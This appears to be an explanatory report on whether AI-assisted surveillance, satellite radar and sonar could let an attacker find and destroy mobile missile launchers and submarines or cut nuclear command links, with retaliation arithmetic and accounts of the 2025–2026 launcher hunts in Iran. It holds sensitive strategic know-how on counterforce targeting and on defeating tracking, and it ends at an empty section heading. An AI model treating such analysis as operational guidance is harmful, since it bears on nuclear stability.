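# How AI and Emerging Technologies Could Undermine Nuclear Second-Strike Capability Through Command, Control and Communications

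## What a second strike needs

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a nuclear response that would do the attacker more harm than the attack could do it good. The threat is credible only if the defender could still retaliate after being attacked. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike. If two countries can each do unacceptable damage that way, a first strike by either "would be suicidal", as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours.

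For most of the nuclear age, strategists generally assumed that only nuclear weapons could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. *Introduction* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026), the opening essay of a collection on emerging technologies, explains why that assumption now looks less safe. Artificial intelligence (AI) applied to surveillance data might help find missiles and submarines that survive by hiding. Fast, precise non-nuclear weapons might then destroy them, and cyber operations might cut off any that survive from their commanders. Judging these threats requires knowing what a country needs in order to retaliate, and the basic account of those needs dates from the late 1950s.

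### Why counting warheads is not enough

Deterrence depends on the force that would survive the worst attack the opponent could mount. Wohlstetter (1958) made this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, against the common belief that two nuclear arsenals automatically cancel each other out. The journalist Richard Rovere had argued that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would hold off a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads, because only a madman would risk ten such explosions. Wohlstetter answered that the bombs would probably never arrive. Even if each bomber sat at its own site, in a shelter that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, its chance of surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million.

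The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving (Schelling, 1980).

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them, rather than its cities. Schelling concluded that a weapon accurate enough to destroy missiles and bombers gives its owner a reason to strike first, because it is most useful before the opponent launches them. A weapon that can only kill civilians gives no such reason, since using it leaves the opponent's forces intact.

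Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, have the fuel to reach enemy territory, get past air and missile defenses, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. Measures that help with one hurdle often make another harder. Spreading weapons over many bases protects them but raises the cost of each, so the same budget buys fewer. Submarines survive attacks well but are hard to reach with orders.

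### How the weapons survive

Silos are underground concrete shafts that each hold one ballistic missile and protect it by being hard to destroy. Their positions are fixed, so an attacker knows where to aim and only has to land a warhead close enough. Schelling pointed out that an aiming error of two or three miles hardly matters against a large city, while a buried missile might take several shots to destroy. Silos therefore offer less protection as warheads become more accurate. The United States keeps all its land-based intercontinental missiles in silos.

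Russia and China also use mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles and survive by moving and by hiding under netting, under bridges or in tunnels. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on 80,000 Hours, alongside Lalwani, that the United States has none because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on the highways.

A ballistic missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and survives by staying undetected, for months if necessary. Most analysts regard it as the hardest of these weapons to destroy, and Britain relies on submarines alone.

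Bombers survive by being away from their bases when the attack lands. That usually means taking off on warning, because keeping them aloft is expensive. Wohlstetter checked the figures given to Congress and found that the average American bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4 percent of the time, though many people in the 1950s believed that a third of the bombers were in the air at any moment. An advantage of bombers over every kind of missile is that the crew can turn back.

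### Warning, decision and orders

A surviving weapon is useless until someone with authority orders its use and the order arrives. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which leaders receive warnings, make decisions and send orders to nuclear forces. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions into which the Pentagon divides this work: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces (carrying out or stopping an attack), and managing them day to day. The American system is the best documented and shows what the parts of NC3 are.

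A second strike first needs warning of an attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes, and radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile in flight. The United States looks for agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, normally infrared and radar, before it treats a warning as reliable. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces the formal guidance on this practice to two false alarms, caused by a training tape in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980.

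The president then has to confer and decide. The main command post is in the Pentagon, with others at Strategic Command's headquarters in Omaha and inside a mountain in Pennsylvania. The Air Force also flies the E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 that can serve as the president's command center if an attack destroys those posts. If the ground posts stop working, a senior officer aboard a separate airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified rules.

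The order itself comes last, as an encrypted Emergency Action Message. It goes out over several routes at once, including ground radio and protected satellites. Most radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so the Navy's E-6B aircraft trails a long wire antenna and transmits to submarines at very low frequency. The E-6B can also send launch commands to the silos if the ground control centers are destroyed.

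By some estimates, the system has about 250 parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives a projected cost of $154 billion for 2025 through 2034. Some of the parts, including the protected satellites, also serve conventional forces. Specialists call this overlap entanglement.

A nuclear command system must always deliver a valid order and never let a weapon go off without one. These requirements conflict because every lock and authentication step meant to prevent an unauthorized or accidental detonation could also fail during a real attack and block a valid order.

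Some governments plan to avoid the problem of survival by firing early. Launch under attack, or launch on warning, means firing nuclear weapons after warning of an incoming attack but before it destroys them. This could save missiles in silos that would otherwise be lost. But an intercontinental missile takes less than thirty minutes to arrive, and detection, assessment and consultation use up some of that time. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, says leaders may have only minutes left to decide. Yet Wohlstetter argued that leaders should want much clearer evidence before firing a missile than before sending off a bomber, because nobody can reliably recall a missile. A country that plans to launch under attack therefore depends less on strong silos and more on its sensors being intact and accurate.

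### The arithmetic of retaliation

A simple product puts the chain together:

R = N × s × c × p

R, the expected number of warheads that reach their targets, is the product of N, s, c and p. N is the number of warheads a country has before the attack, s is the share that survives it, c is the chance that someone with authority is alive to give the order and that it gets through, and p is the share of launched warheads that penetrates the opponent's defenses. A very low value for any one of these terms therefore keeps R low even when the others are high.

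A hypothetical country has 200 warheads, of which 60 (30 percent) survive a first strike. Of the warheads it launches, 80 percent penetrate the attacker's defenses, so 48 would arrive if every launch order got through (c = 1). The expected number is about 43 if c is 0.9, and about 10 if the attacker damages the command system badly enough to lower c to 0.2.

Ten warheads would still be a catastrophe for any attacker, but whether an average of ten is enough to deter one depends on how the command system fails. If each surviving weapon has its own separate 20 percent chance of receiving the order, the number arriving will nearly always be close to ten, and the chance that none arrives is roughly one in 35,000. Suppose instead that any failure would cut off every weapon at once, because the leaders are dead or all the links are down. There is then an 80 percent chance that nothing arrives and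 a 20 percent chance that about 48 warheads do. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the number arriving is almost never close to ten.

Real systems fall between the two. Aircraft, satellites and radio stations give an order several independent routes, which makes total failure less likely. But Hays notes that many important American sites cluster around Washington, Colorado Springs and a few other places, where a coordinated attack could degrade several of them at once.

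The all-or-nothing case is worrying because the two sides could read it differently. A 20 percent chance of losing dozens of cities would deter a cautious attacker, but the defender would focus on the 80 percent chance of being unable to retaliate at all, and might want to act quickly to change that.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no side has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build up its forces out of fear (arms-race stability). Definitions vary, and Gavin (2026) says in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that no clear one has ever emerged, though the core idea of mutual vulnerability is easy enough to follow. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of university lecture notes, roughly gauges crisis instability by the gap between the damage a country could do by striking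 first and by striking second, so a wider gap means a higher penalty for waiting.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could end up at war merely because each feared the other's fear. In the version of the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also thinks there is some probability P that the other will attack for no good reason. Waiting is then worth (1 − P) − Ph, and attacking is worth (1 − P)h. Waiting is the better choice only while

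P < 1 − h

If h is 0.5, peace survives any suspicion below one half, but if h is 0.9, a suspicion of just over one in ten makes attack the better choice. The prospect of disarming the opponent raises h more than anything else, so vulnerable forces reduce how much distrust peace can survive. Peace fails even if only one side's suspicion passes the threshold, because the other side can see that an attack is coming and does better to attack as well.

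In this simple model, fear does not feed on itself. Below the limit nothing happens, however much each side worries. Schelling got a true spiral by assuming either that people shoot out of nervousness instead of calculation, or that a group decides by vote and its members differ in how easily they are frightened. Even a single, calculating government can be drawn into a spiral if its warning system is imperfect. A side that grows more afraid will set its alarm to react to weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its opponent good reason to make its own alarm more sensitive.

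Fewer weapons do not always make an arms race more stable, because larger equal forces can be harder to disarm and harder to cheat against. Schelling imagined a country that needs 100 missiles to survive a first strike, in which each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the country's missiles. If the country starts with 200, the attacker needs a little over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Schelling called this example greatly simplified and too specialized to be a strong argument for arms races. Still, it explains why a country that doubts enough of its missiles would survive may decide to build more.

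Governments have never fully accepted the conclusion that they should want their opponents' forces to be safe. American war planning during the Cold War aimed at more than mutual vulnerability, and Gavin recounts that Schelling himself advised President Kennedy in 1961 on using nuclear weapons to signal resolve over Berlin. Schelling also acknowledged that the Navy had to search for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviet Union found one first, even though it should also hope that the search would fail.

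### Three routes to undermining retaliation

Lalwani and Winter-Levy distinguish three ways a state could take away a rival's second strike. It could destroy the weapons, which means finding every silo, mobile launcher and submarine and hitting them all at once. It could disable the command system, so that the crews of the surviving weapons never receive an order. Or it could build missile defenses that can intercept whatever the rival launches. These are attacks on s, c and p in the formula. Because the terms multiply, an attacker could combine partial success on all three.

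Neither side knows the true value of any of these terms, because no war has revealed them. Each government works from estimates of its own forces and guesses about its opponent's. A government that wrongly believes an opponent can track its submarines therefore has the same reasons to change its behavior as one whose belief is correct. Shanahan, a retired American general, argues that AI capable of reliably locating mobile launchers or submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate and so strengthen the case for striking first. Trinkunas and Lin expect that threatened states might adopt launch on warning, lower their threshold for nuclear use, or give nuclear weapons a larger place in their strategy.

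## Finding mobile missile launchers on land

A mobile launcher has little protection once an attacker knows where it is. Even a small missile fired from a drone can disable one, so the number that survive a first strike depends mostly on how many the attacker can find.

### From a sighting to a destroyed launcher

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect a possible launcher, identify it, track it as it moves, pass its location to a weapon, strike it, and confirm that the strike worked. AI helps most with the early steps. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images, intercepted signals and aircraft data than its analysts can analyze. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so pictures for training image-recognition software are easy to get. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*,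 writes that algorithms could merge data from many sensors to follow launchers almost in real time. Software could also use road maps, driving speeds and past movements to predict where a launcher will go next.

Prediction matters because the search area grows quickly once a launcher is lost. At 40 kilometers per hour, a launcher covers about 6.7 kilometers in ten minutes. If it could drive in any direction, the search area would be about 140 square kilometers after ten minutes and about 5,000 after an hour. These are upper bounds, since roads constrain heavy vehicles. A launcher confined to a single road would be somewhere on a stretch about 13 kilometers long after ten minutes.

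Identification is also difficult because launchers are rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among a million vehicles of similar size, and a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) catches 99 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other vehicles. It would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 other vehicles, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be correct.

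Combining data from different sensors can fix much of this problem. If a second sensor had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were unrelated, it would clear all but about one of the thousand trucks. About 99 percent of the vehicles that both sensors flagged would then be launchers, though the two sensors together would miss two of the hundred launchers. The gain depends on the errors being unrelated, and a truck carrying a convincing dummy missile might fool both a camera and a radar.

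Even a very good attacker would probably miss at least one launcher. If each of 100 launchers has an independent 95 percent chance of being destroyed, five survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 0.6 percent (0.95 to the 100th power). For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would have to succeed against each one about 99.3 percent of the time. Even 95 percent would be hard to achieve, because all five steps from detection to the strike have to succeed. If the steps were equally reliable, each would have to work about 99 percent of the time.

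In practice, an attacker's failures would be correlated, because a single hidden valley or unknown tunnel could save a dozen launchers together. For the same average number of surviving launchers, this correlation makes it more likely that the attacker destroys every launcher, but it also means that more tend to survive when any do.

### Radar satellites and the gaps between them

Camera satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky, so continuous tracking requires radar. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that camera satellites can be used about 30 percent of the time over land. They also checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that satellites could have photographed all four at once less than 1 percent of the time.

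Synthetic aperture radar sends radio pulses toward the ground and combines the echoes it collects as the satellite moves, producing an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. It works at night and through cloud. Moving-target detection relies on the Doppler effect, the slight change in an echo's frequency when the reflecting object is moving. This is hard to do from orbit because the satellite's own speed shifts the frequency far more than a truck's does, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 detected passenger cars moving at only 8 kilometers per hour. An attacker would want both methods, since a launcher that parks disappears from the moving-target data and has to be found again in an image.

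Revisit time is the time between one look at a place and the next. In 2024, the American company Planet had 21 SkySat satellites, which could photograph a given spot about six times a day, or once every four hours. Planet planned to raise this to 30 times a day, which would still leave gaps averaging 48 minutes. A launcher moving at 40 kilometers per hour could drive 32 kilometers in that time.

Closing such gaps with radar used to look unaffordable. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined several designs for a military system to track mobile launchers. The most capable had 21 satellites and would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to build, and about as much again to run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-meter resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising average coverage to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing roughly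 $1 billion. Congress had already canceled an early Pentagon program over similar cost concerns.

Satellites have since become far cheaper. By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 radar satellites that cost $5 million to $10 million each and could resolve details as small as 25 centimeters. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each one covers about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the satellites in the 2007 study. At that rate, a hundred of them would cost $500 million to $1 billion and cover as much ground as a single billion-dollar satellite, so searching a large area may not have become much cheaper. The improvement is that a hundred satellites pass overhead much more often than one. Constellations of hundreds or thousands could keep the Earth's surface under persistent watch.

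By 2024, the United States and China were both moving toward large satellite constellations. China had launched more than 400 satellites in two years as part of an effort to use them for military surveillance and targeting. The US Space Development Agency had begun building networks of many small satellites. Both programs mainly serve conventional operations, but neither country can be sure that the other won't use its satellites to look for nuclear launchers.

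Satellites can also locate a launcher by its radio transmissions, if these are distinctive enough. Aircraft and drones can get closer and stay longer, but they cannot legally fly over another country in peacetime, and air defenses can shoot them down in wartime.

### Lieber and Press on the end of hiding

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is steadily undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. It concludes that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal. Its argument relies on a model of accuracy and a model of sensing, which deserve different amounts of confidence.

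The accuracy model applies to silos. *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, a summary for physicists by Lieber and Press, puts the chance that the best American land-based warhead of 1985 would destroy a Soviet silo at 54 percent. If two warheads are aimed at each silo, both fail about 21 percent of the time, which leaves 42 of 200 silos intact. By 2018 the chance had risen to about 75 percent for a land-based missile, and from less than 10 percent to about 80 percent for the most effective submarine-launched warhead. Lieber and Press calculated that a comparable strike in 2018 could destroy all 200 silos.

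Two independent shots, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo, would still leave about eight silos intact, so something else must explain the fall to zero. The explanation is probably Lieber and Press's argument about why warheads fail. A warhead that misses throws up a cloud of dust that can destroy later warheads headed for the same silo, so planners gained little from aiming more than two at each target. Lieber and Press argue that modern warheads hardly ever miss, and that most of the remaining failures are missile malfunctions. A missile that malfunctions leaves no dust cloud over the silo, and if crews can detect the failure, they can reassign its target to a reserve missile within minutes.

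They acknowledge that these results come only from a targeting model. The model leaves out the skill of the attacking forces, errors in intelligence, and the possibility that the defender launches on warning. Still, the trend it describes is hard to dispute for fixed targets.

The evidence on mobile launchers is thinner. One study used commercial mapping software to estimate how much of North Korea's road network American sensors could watch. It found that existing radar satellites could image the roads around the country's missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and that existing drones could watch the entire network constantly. The drones are essential to this result because a launcher moving at 40 kilometers per hour could be anywhere within 60 kilometers after 90 minutes, so satellites alone would keep losing it.

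The model measures only whether a sensor could have a road in view, not whether anyone would recognize a launcher on that road or destroy it before it moved. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, thought readers could overestimate how vulnerable mobile launchers are, and pointed out that Lieber and Press admit in a footnote that the North Korean result does not apply directly to Russia or China. China has about 80 times North Korea's area. Lieber and Press also say that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge."

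### The hunts for Scuds and for Iranian launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews hid the launchers for their Scuds, a type of Soviet-designed ballistic missile, under bridges by day and fired at night. American and British forces repeatedly failed to find them, even with special forces on the ground, according to Ynetnews. A Belfer Center brief on the work of Lieber and Press compares current capabilities with those of that war, and argues that the United States could now search with much better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors.

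Israel did much better against Iran's mobile launchers in the twelve-day war of June 2025. It eliminated about half of an estimated 400, according to Hvylya's *Foreign Affairs details how Iran's missile launches handed Israel a strategic advantage*, which summarizes an article by the analysts Grajewski and Panda. *Race to the Bottom*, an analysis in the newsletter Missile Matters, calls this arguably the first air campaign to destroy mobile launchers on a large scale.

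Better sensors were only part of the reason. The newsletter gives much of the credit to prewar intelligence on where Iran kept its launchers. Israel had also learned from Iran's earlier missile attacks how the launcher crews operated. Above all, Israeli aircraft could fly over Iran. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* notes that Israel gained control of the air in less than four days. According to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), aircraft then hit launchers as they came out of their underground bases and struck the tunnel entrances to trap the missiles still inside.

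The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and this time the hunt for launchers lasted weeks. Iran spread its launchers across the country and hid them in barns, in thickets and under bridges, according to The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026). A crew that drove out to fire had only minutes to escape the drones and satellites overhead. By mid-March Israeli officials said they had destroyed about two-thirds of the launchers. Yet The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reported that this figure had barely moved during a week of heavy bombing. The attackers may have destroyed the launchers they could find early on and then been unable to find the rest.

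Later estimates disagree widely. In early April, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that American intelligence believed about half of Iran's launchers were intact. Israel's military estimated that only 20 to 25 percent were still operational. Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (2026) says these two estimates differ mostly because Israel, unlike the United States, counted launchers trapped in bombed tunnels as lost. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, by the pseudonymous blogger secretaryrofdefenserock, cites a Washington Post report that the CIA put the surviving share of mobile launchers at roughly 75 percent.

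That spread suggests how hard the last of the six steps is. After weeks of bombing, with aircraft over the country, the attackers' estimates of how many launchers were left still differed by more than a factor of three. Video of strikes doesn't settle the count either. Janes noticed that a launcher destroyed in Israeli footage from June 2025 was an old type whose missiles cannot reach Israel. In November 2026 a former CIA analyst told The Wall Street Journal that estimates of Iran's forces can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*).

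It is unclear how much AI contributed to any of this. This Is Beirut's *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?* reports security experts' view that AI-assisted analysis and better sensors greatly shortened the time between detecting a launcher and striking it. Their claim is believable, but it comes without measurements and does not separate the effect of the software from that of the drones, spies and weak air defenses.

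### How far Iran resembles a nuclear power

A disarming strike has to meet a much higher standard than the campaigns against Iran did. QOSHE's *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers* gives an Israeli estimate of 470 launchers before most of the losses of 2026. If Israel was right that only 20 to 25 percent remained operational, Iran still had around 100. Putting the rest out of action was a considerable success for a conventional air force, because each launcher lost meant fewer missiles landing on Israeli cities, but leaving 100 would have been a disaster if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads.

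The attackers also had weeks to find Iran's launchers. Iranian crews repeatedly came out to fire, and each launch gave the attackers another chance to see where the launchers hid. A nuclear launcher can stay under cover until it fires, perhaps only once. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that an attacker would have to destroy all of a nuclear opponent's launchers within minutes or hours, in coordination with strikes on the opponent's other forces. The attacker could not expect to have drones circling over Russia or China when the attack began.

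Horowitz's main objection is that knowing where a launcher is at one moment is not enough, because it will have moved by the time the attacker sends its location to a weapon and the weapon arrives. He thinks that assuming an attacker could track and strike simultaneously places a lot of faith in uncertain technologies. The objection is much weaker when a drone carries both the camera and the missile, as over Iran. It is very strong without aircraft overhead, and it applies fully to a ballistic missile that takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. In 30 minutes, a launcher traveling at 40 kilometers per hour could reach any point in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometers.

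A crude way around this is to use nuclear weapons to destroy everywhere the launcher could have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that such a barrage would take between several and a dozen warheads per launcher if the launcher has to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it can choose among roads or drive off them. For 100 launchers, that is a few hundred to several thousand warheads. AI could make the biggest difference here. If better prediction cut the area to be hit by a factor of ten, a barrage that had been impossible might become possible, though still very large.

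In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) reached a similarly mixed conclusion about China's DF-31. Li doubted that the space radar then proposed in the United States could track the launchers persistently, but thought the American arsenal was large enough that their survival was not guaranteed.

An attacker could instead send new target locations to missiles already in flight. The United States has chosen not to equip its nuclear missiles to receive such updates because it fears an enemy could interfere with the updates or even divert the warhead. The warheads on its ballistic missiles also cannot maneuver once they are released, about ten minutes after launch. Using satellite tracking in this way would require many new long-range missiles.

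The comparison with Iran can also make nuclear launchers look safer than they are. Many may be in their garrisons when a crisis begins, and persistent surveillance could reveal preparations to move them. An attacker that believed war was coming would then have a reason to strike before the launchers dispersed. Some nuclear-armed countries are also more like Iran than China. North Korea, for example, is small and faces a far richer opponent, so the Iranian campaigns should worry its leaders much more than they worry Russian or Chinese leaders.

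### What the defender can do

Defenders have many ways to make the search harder, and some are very cheap. Lalwani describes work by Thomas MacDonald on countermeasures as simple as covering roads with netting. Driving faster also helps, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be in after a given time. In a crisis, a defender might also attack the satellites.

Decoys multiply the number of targets. If a country with 100 launchers added 900 dummies that no sensor could tell from the real ones, the attacker would have to hit all 1,000 vehicles. At 12 warheads per vehicle, that would take 12,000 warheads.

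Disguise may work even better. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had a program to build an intercontinental missile and its launcher into a vehicle that looked like a common semi-truck and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran say that no satellite image, however sharp, could have distinguished these launchers from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary trucks on Soviet roads. If the disguise were perfect, the classifier in the earlier example would flag launchers only as often as other trucks, 0.1 percent of the time, and would most likely miss all 100.

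A defender can counter radar with jammers and radar-absorbing materials. To avoid giving away their positions by radio, crews can send very short bursts or use buried cables. AI could also help the defender by generating fake radio traffic that is hard to tell from real traffic. Hundreds of cheap transmitters could broadcast it for every genuine one.

Tunnels protected Iran's missiles from direct hits, but the entrances were fixed targets that Israeli aircraft could block. A blocked launcher cannot retaliate at once, but it may be able to later. Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence* reported in April 2026 that Iran could repair or dig out many of its remaining launchers, so an attacker that counted blocked launchers as destroyed would be taking a serious risk. Dispersing launchers keeps an attacker from trapping them by blocking a few entrances, but it takes them away from their guards and makes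 them depend more on radio.

None of this gives the defender a permanent advantage. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the methods for finding them as evolving in response to each other. The defender does have an advantage in secrecy, since it can keep its best tricks out of peacetime exercises. Software trained on peacetime images might then fail on the first day of a war, and an attacker planning a disarming strike would have no time to retrain it. Fetter and Sankaran think a capable country should be able to defeat persistent tracking by such means. They are less sure that its leaders would trust concealment enough not to build more nuclear weapons.

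## Finding ballistic missile submarines at sea

A submarine can hide just by diving, while a launcher on land needs netting, tunnels or a good disguise. Submarines are difficult to find once they are deep. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, assumes that satellites can see any submarine in port or on the surface.

### Why the sea hides them

Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves within a short distance, so the cameras and radars that can follow a truck are nearly useless against a submerged boat. Low-frequency sound travels far, but layers of warmer and colder water bend it, and the seabed and surface scatter it. In measurements off the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction could alter how much sound was lost along the way by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000 in intensity. Stefanick notes that such variations can affect detection range more than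 decades of work to make submarines quieter.

Modern boats also make very little noise, because their builders isolate the machinery from the hull and design propellers to run quietly. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other.

The sea around ballistic missile submarines is getting noisier. Shipping noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, has recently risen by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in intensity. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming water is also shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

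### Listening and pinging

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones and transmits nothing. Its range depends heavily on the target's speed. Chinese navy researchers estimated how far away American systems could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometer gap in Japan's southern islands that leads to the Pacific. A long array on the seabed could detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometers and a fast one at 50 to 90. An array towed behind a ship could detect a slow one at only 1 to 6 kilometers.

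Chokepoints like this are the best places for seabed sensors, but the number of arrays needed depends on their detection range, which is uncertain. Two arrays would cover the strait if the range were 63 kilometers, but it would take 25 if the range were 5 kilometers. An opponent could also jam the arrays or attack the links that carry their data.

AI helps most with passive sonar. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed the technologies most often expected to expose submarines and found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, an improvement Sanchez judged to be incremental. A neural network trained on recordings can pick out a submarine's sound better than older software can, but Stefanick found that the published algorithms still perform worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise. Making any detector more sensitive also produces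 more false alarms, which add up in a search of a large area because it involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour.

Active sonar emits a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine. In the Yellow Sea, one type has a typical range of 3.5 to 5 kilometers. AI can help separate a hull's echo from the seabed's, but a submarine's crew can usually hear the pulse from far beyond the sonar's detection range and has time to leave. Some systems place silent receivers far from the transmitter so the crew cannot locate them. These systems suit a navy guarding its own waters, which can accept being heard.

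### Magnetism, radar and lasers

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Existing sensors can detect this distortion at about one kilometer, so aircraft mostly use them to confirm a sonar contact. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor must be eight times as sensitive to double its range. Some people claim that quantum magnetometers, which measure the field through its effect on atoms, could reach 6 kilometers. That would take a 216-fold improvement in sensitivity, and such a sensor would also pick up more natural magnetic noise and be easier to fool with decoys.

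Chinese researchers have tested a quantum magnetometer mounted on a drone. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that tracking submarines with it would require a huge network of sensors in places such as the Taiwan Strait. AI could combine the magnetic readings with sonar data but could not extend the range of a submarine's magnetic field.

Satellite radar can sometimes detect the disturbance that a submarine's wake makes at the surface, though it cannot penetrate the water. American and Soviet scientists worked on this from the 1970s. In a Chinese simulation, the chance of detection dropped sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, the wind was strong, or the radar was on a distant platform. Missile submarines on patrol are both slow and deep. AI might recognize faint wake patterns, but it would also have to distinguish them from ship wakes and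 natural currents. Stefanick sees no evidence that satellites can reliably detect submarine wakes, though aircraft radar might find attack submarines (which hunt ships and other submarines) moving fast in shallow water.

Lidar fires laser pulses into the sea and measures the light that comes back. It reaches only the upper layers of the ocean and does not work through clouds, which cover the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 percent of the time. A satellite moves at about 7 kilometers per second, so hitting a hull 10 meters wide with three pulses would take about 2,000 pulses a second. At one joule per pulse, searching a single narrow track would require a 2-kilowatt laser. AI could sort the returns, but any other object the size of the hull would still produce a false contact. Sanchez concluded that lidar and space-based sensors would need advances far beyond what now looks plausible.

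### The search problem

If a hunter loses contact with a submarine moving at 5 knots, a day later it could be anywhere within 222 kilometers of its last known position. That area is about 155,000 square kilometers, larger than Greece.

Stefanick worked through a search for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometers, roughly the area of either China's or Russia's protected waters. Ten American attack submarines do the searching. They move at 10 kilometers per hour and detect everything within 10 kilometers. They also know which fifth of the area each target is in, face no resistance and have no false alarms. If the targets stood still, a full sweep would take 63 days. But a moving boat can slip into water that the hunters have already covered, so the chance of having found it by time t follows a curve that never quite reaches 1:

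P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Here T is 63 days, the time a full sweep takes. After 180 days, the chance of finding a given boat is about 95 percent, and the chance of finding all five is 77 percent. After 60 days, the chance of finding all five is about 10 percent.

By the same formula, if AI doubled the detection range to 20 kilometers, the search would take 90 days instead of 180. To finish in a week, the hunters would need a range of about 260 kilometers or, at the original 10-kilometer range, about 260 attack submarines, compared with the 50 the US Navy had in 2022.

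A disarming strike also requires tracking every missile submarine at sea at the same time. Lokmat Times' *China's PLA threatens US underwater dominance* estimates that China has six Type 094 missile submarines. If all six were at sea and the United States had an independent 90 percent chance of tracking each one, its chance of tracking all six would be about 53 percent. Raising that to 90 percent would require about a 98 percent chance for each boat. Some boats are normally in port, though, where they are easy targets, so a surprise attack in peacetime would be easier than one after the fleet had gone to sea.

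### What happened in the Cold War

A navy can avoid having to search for a submarine by following it from the moment it leaves port. The United States did this to Soviet missile submarines for years. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." Soviet boats were easier to track because they were noisier than American ones, and because those heading for the Atlantic had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues from this record that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts believe.

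No war ever tested Jeremiah's confidence, but the record is the best evidence that a large submarine force can be tracked while outsiders consider it safe. It also shows how a navy can respond to tracking. Longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, where ships, aircraft and attack submarines could protect them. Western analysts called these areas bastions. The Soviet Navy also searched behind its departing submarines for anyone following, a practice called delousing.

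The US Maritime Strategy of 1986 called for attacking Soviet missile submarines inside their bastions throughout a war. The US Navy then had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific.

Quieter boats have since made trailing harder. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so the trailing submarine has to maneuver to locate its target. To do this, it must be able to move faster than the target without being heard. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its former advantage in quietness.

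### Following a boat with drones

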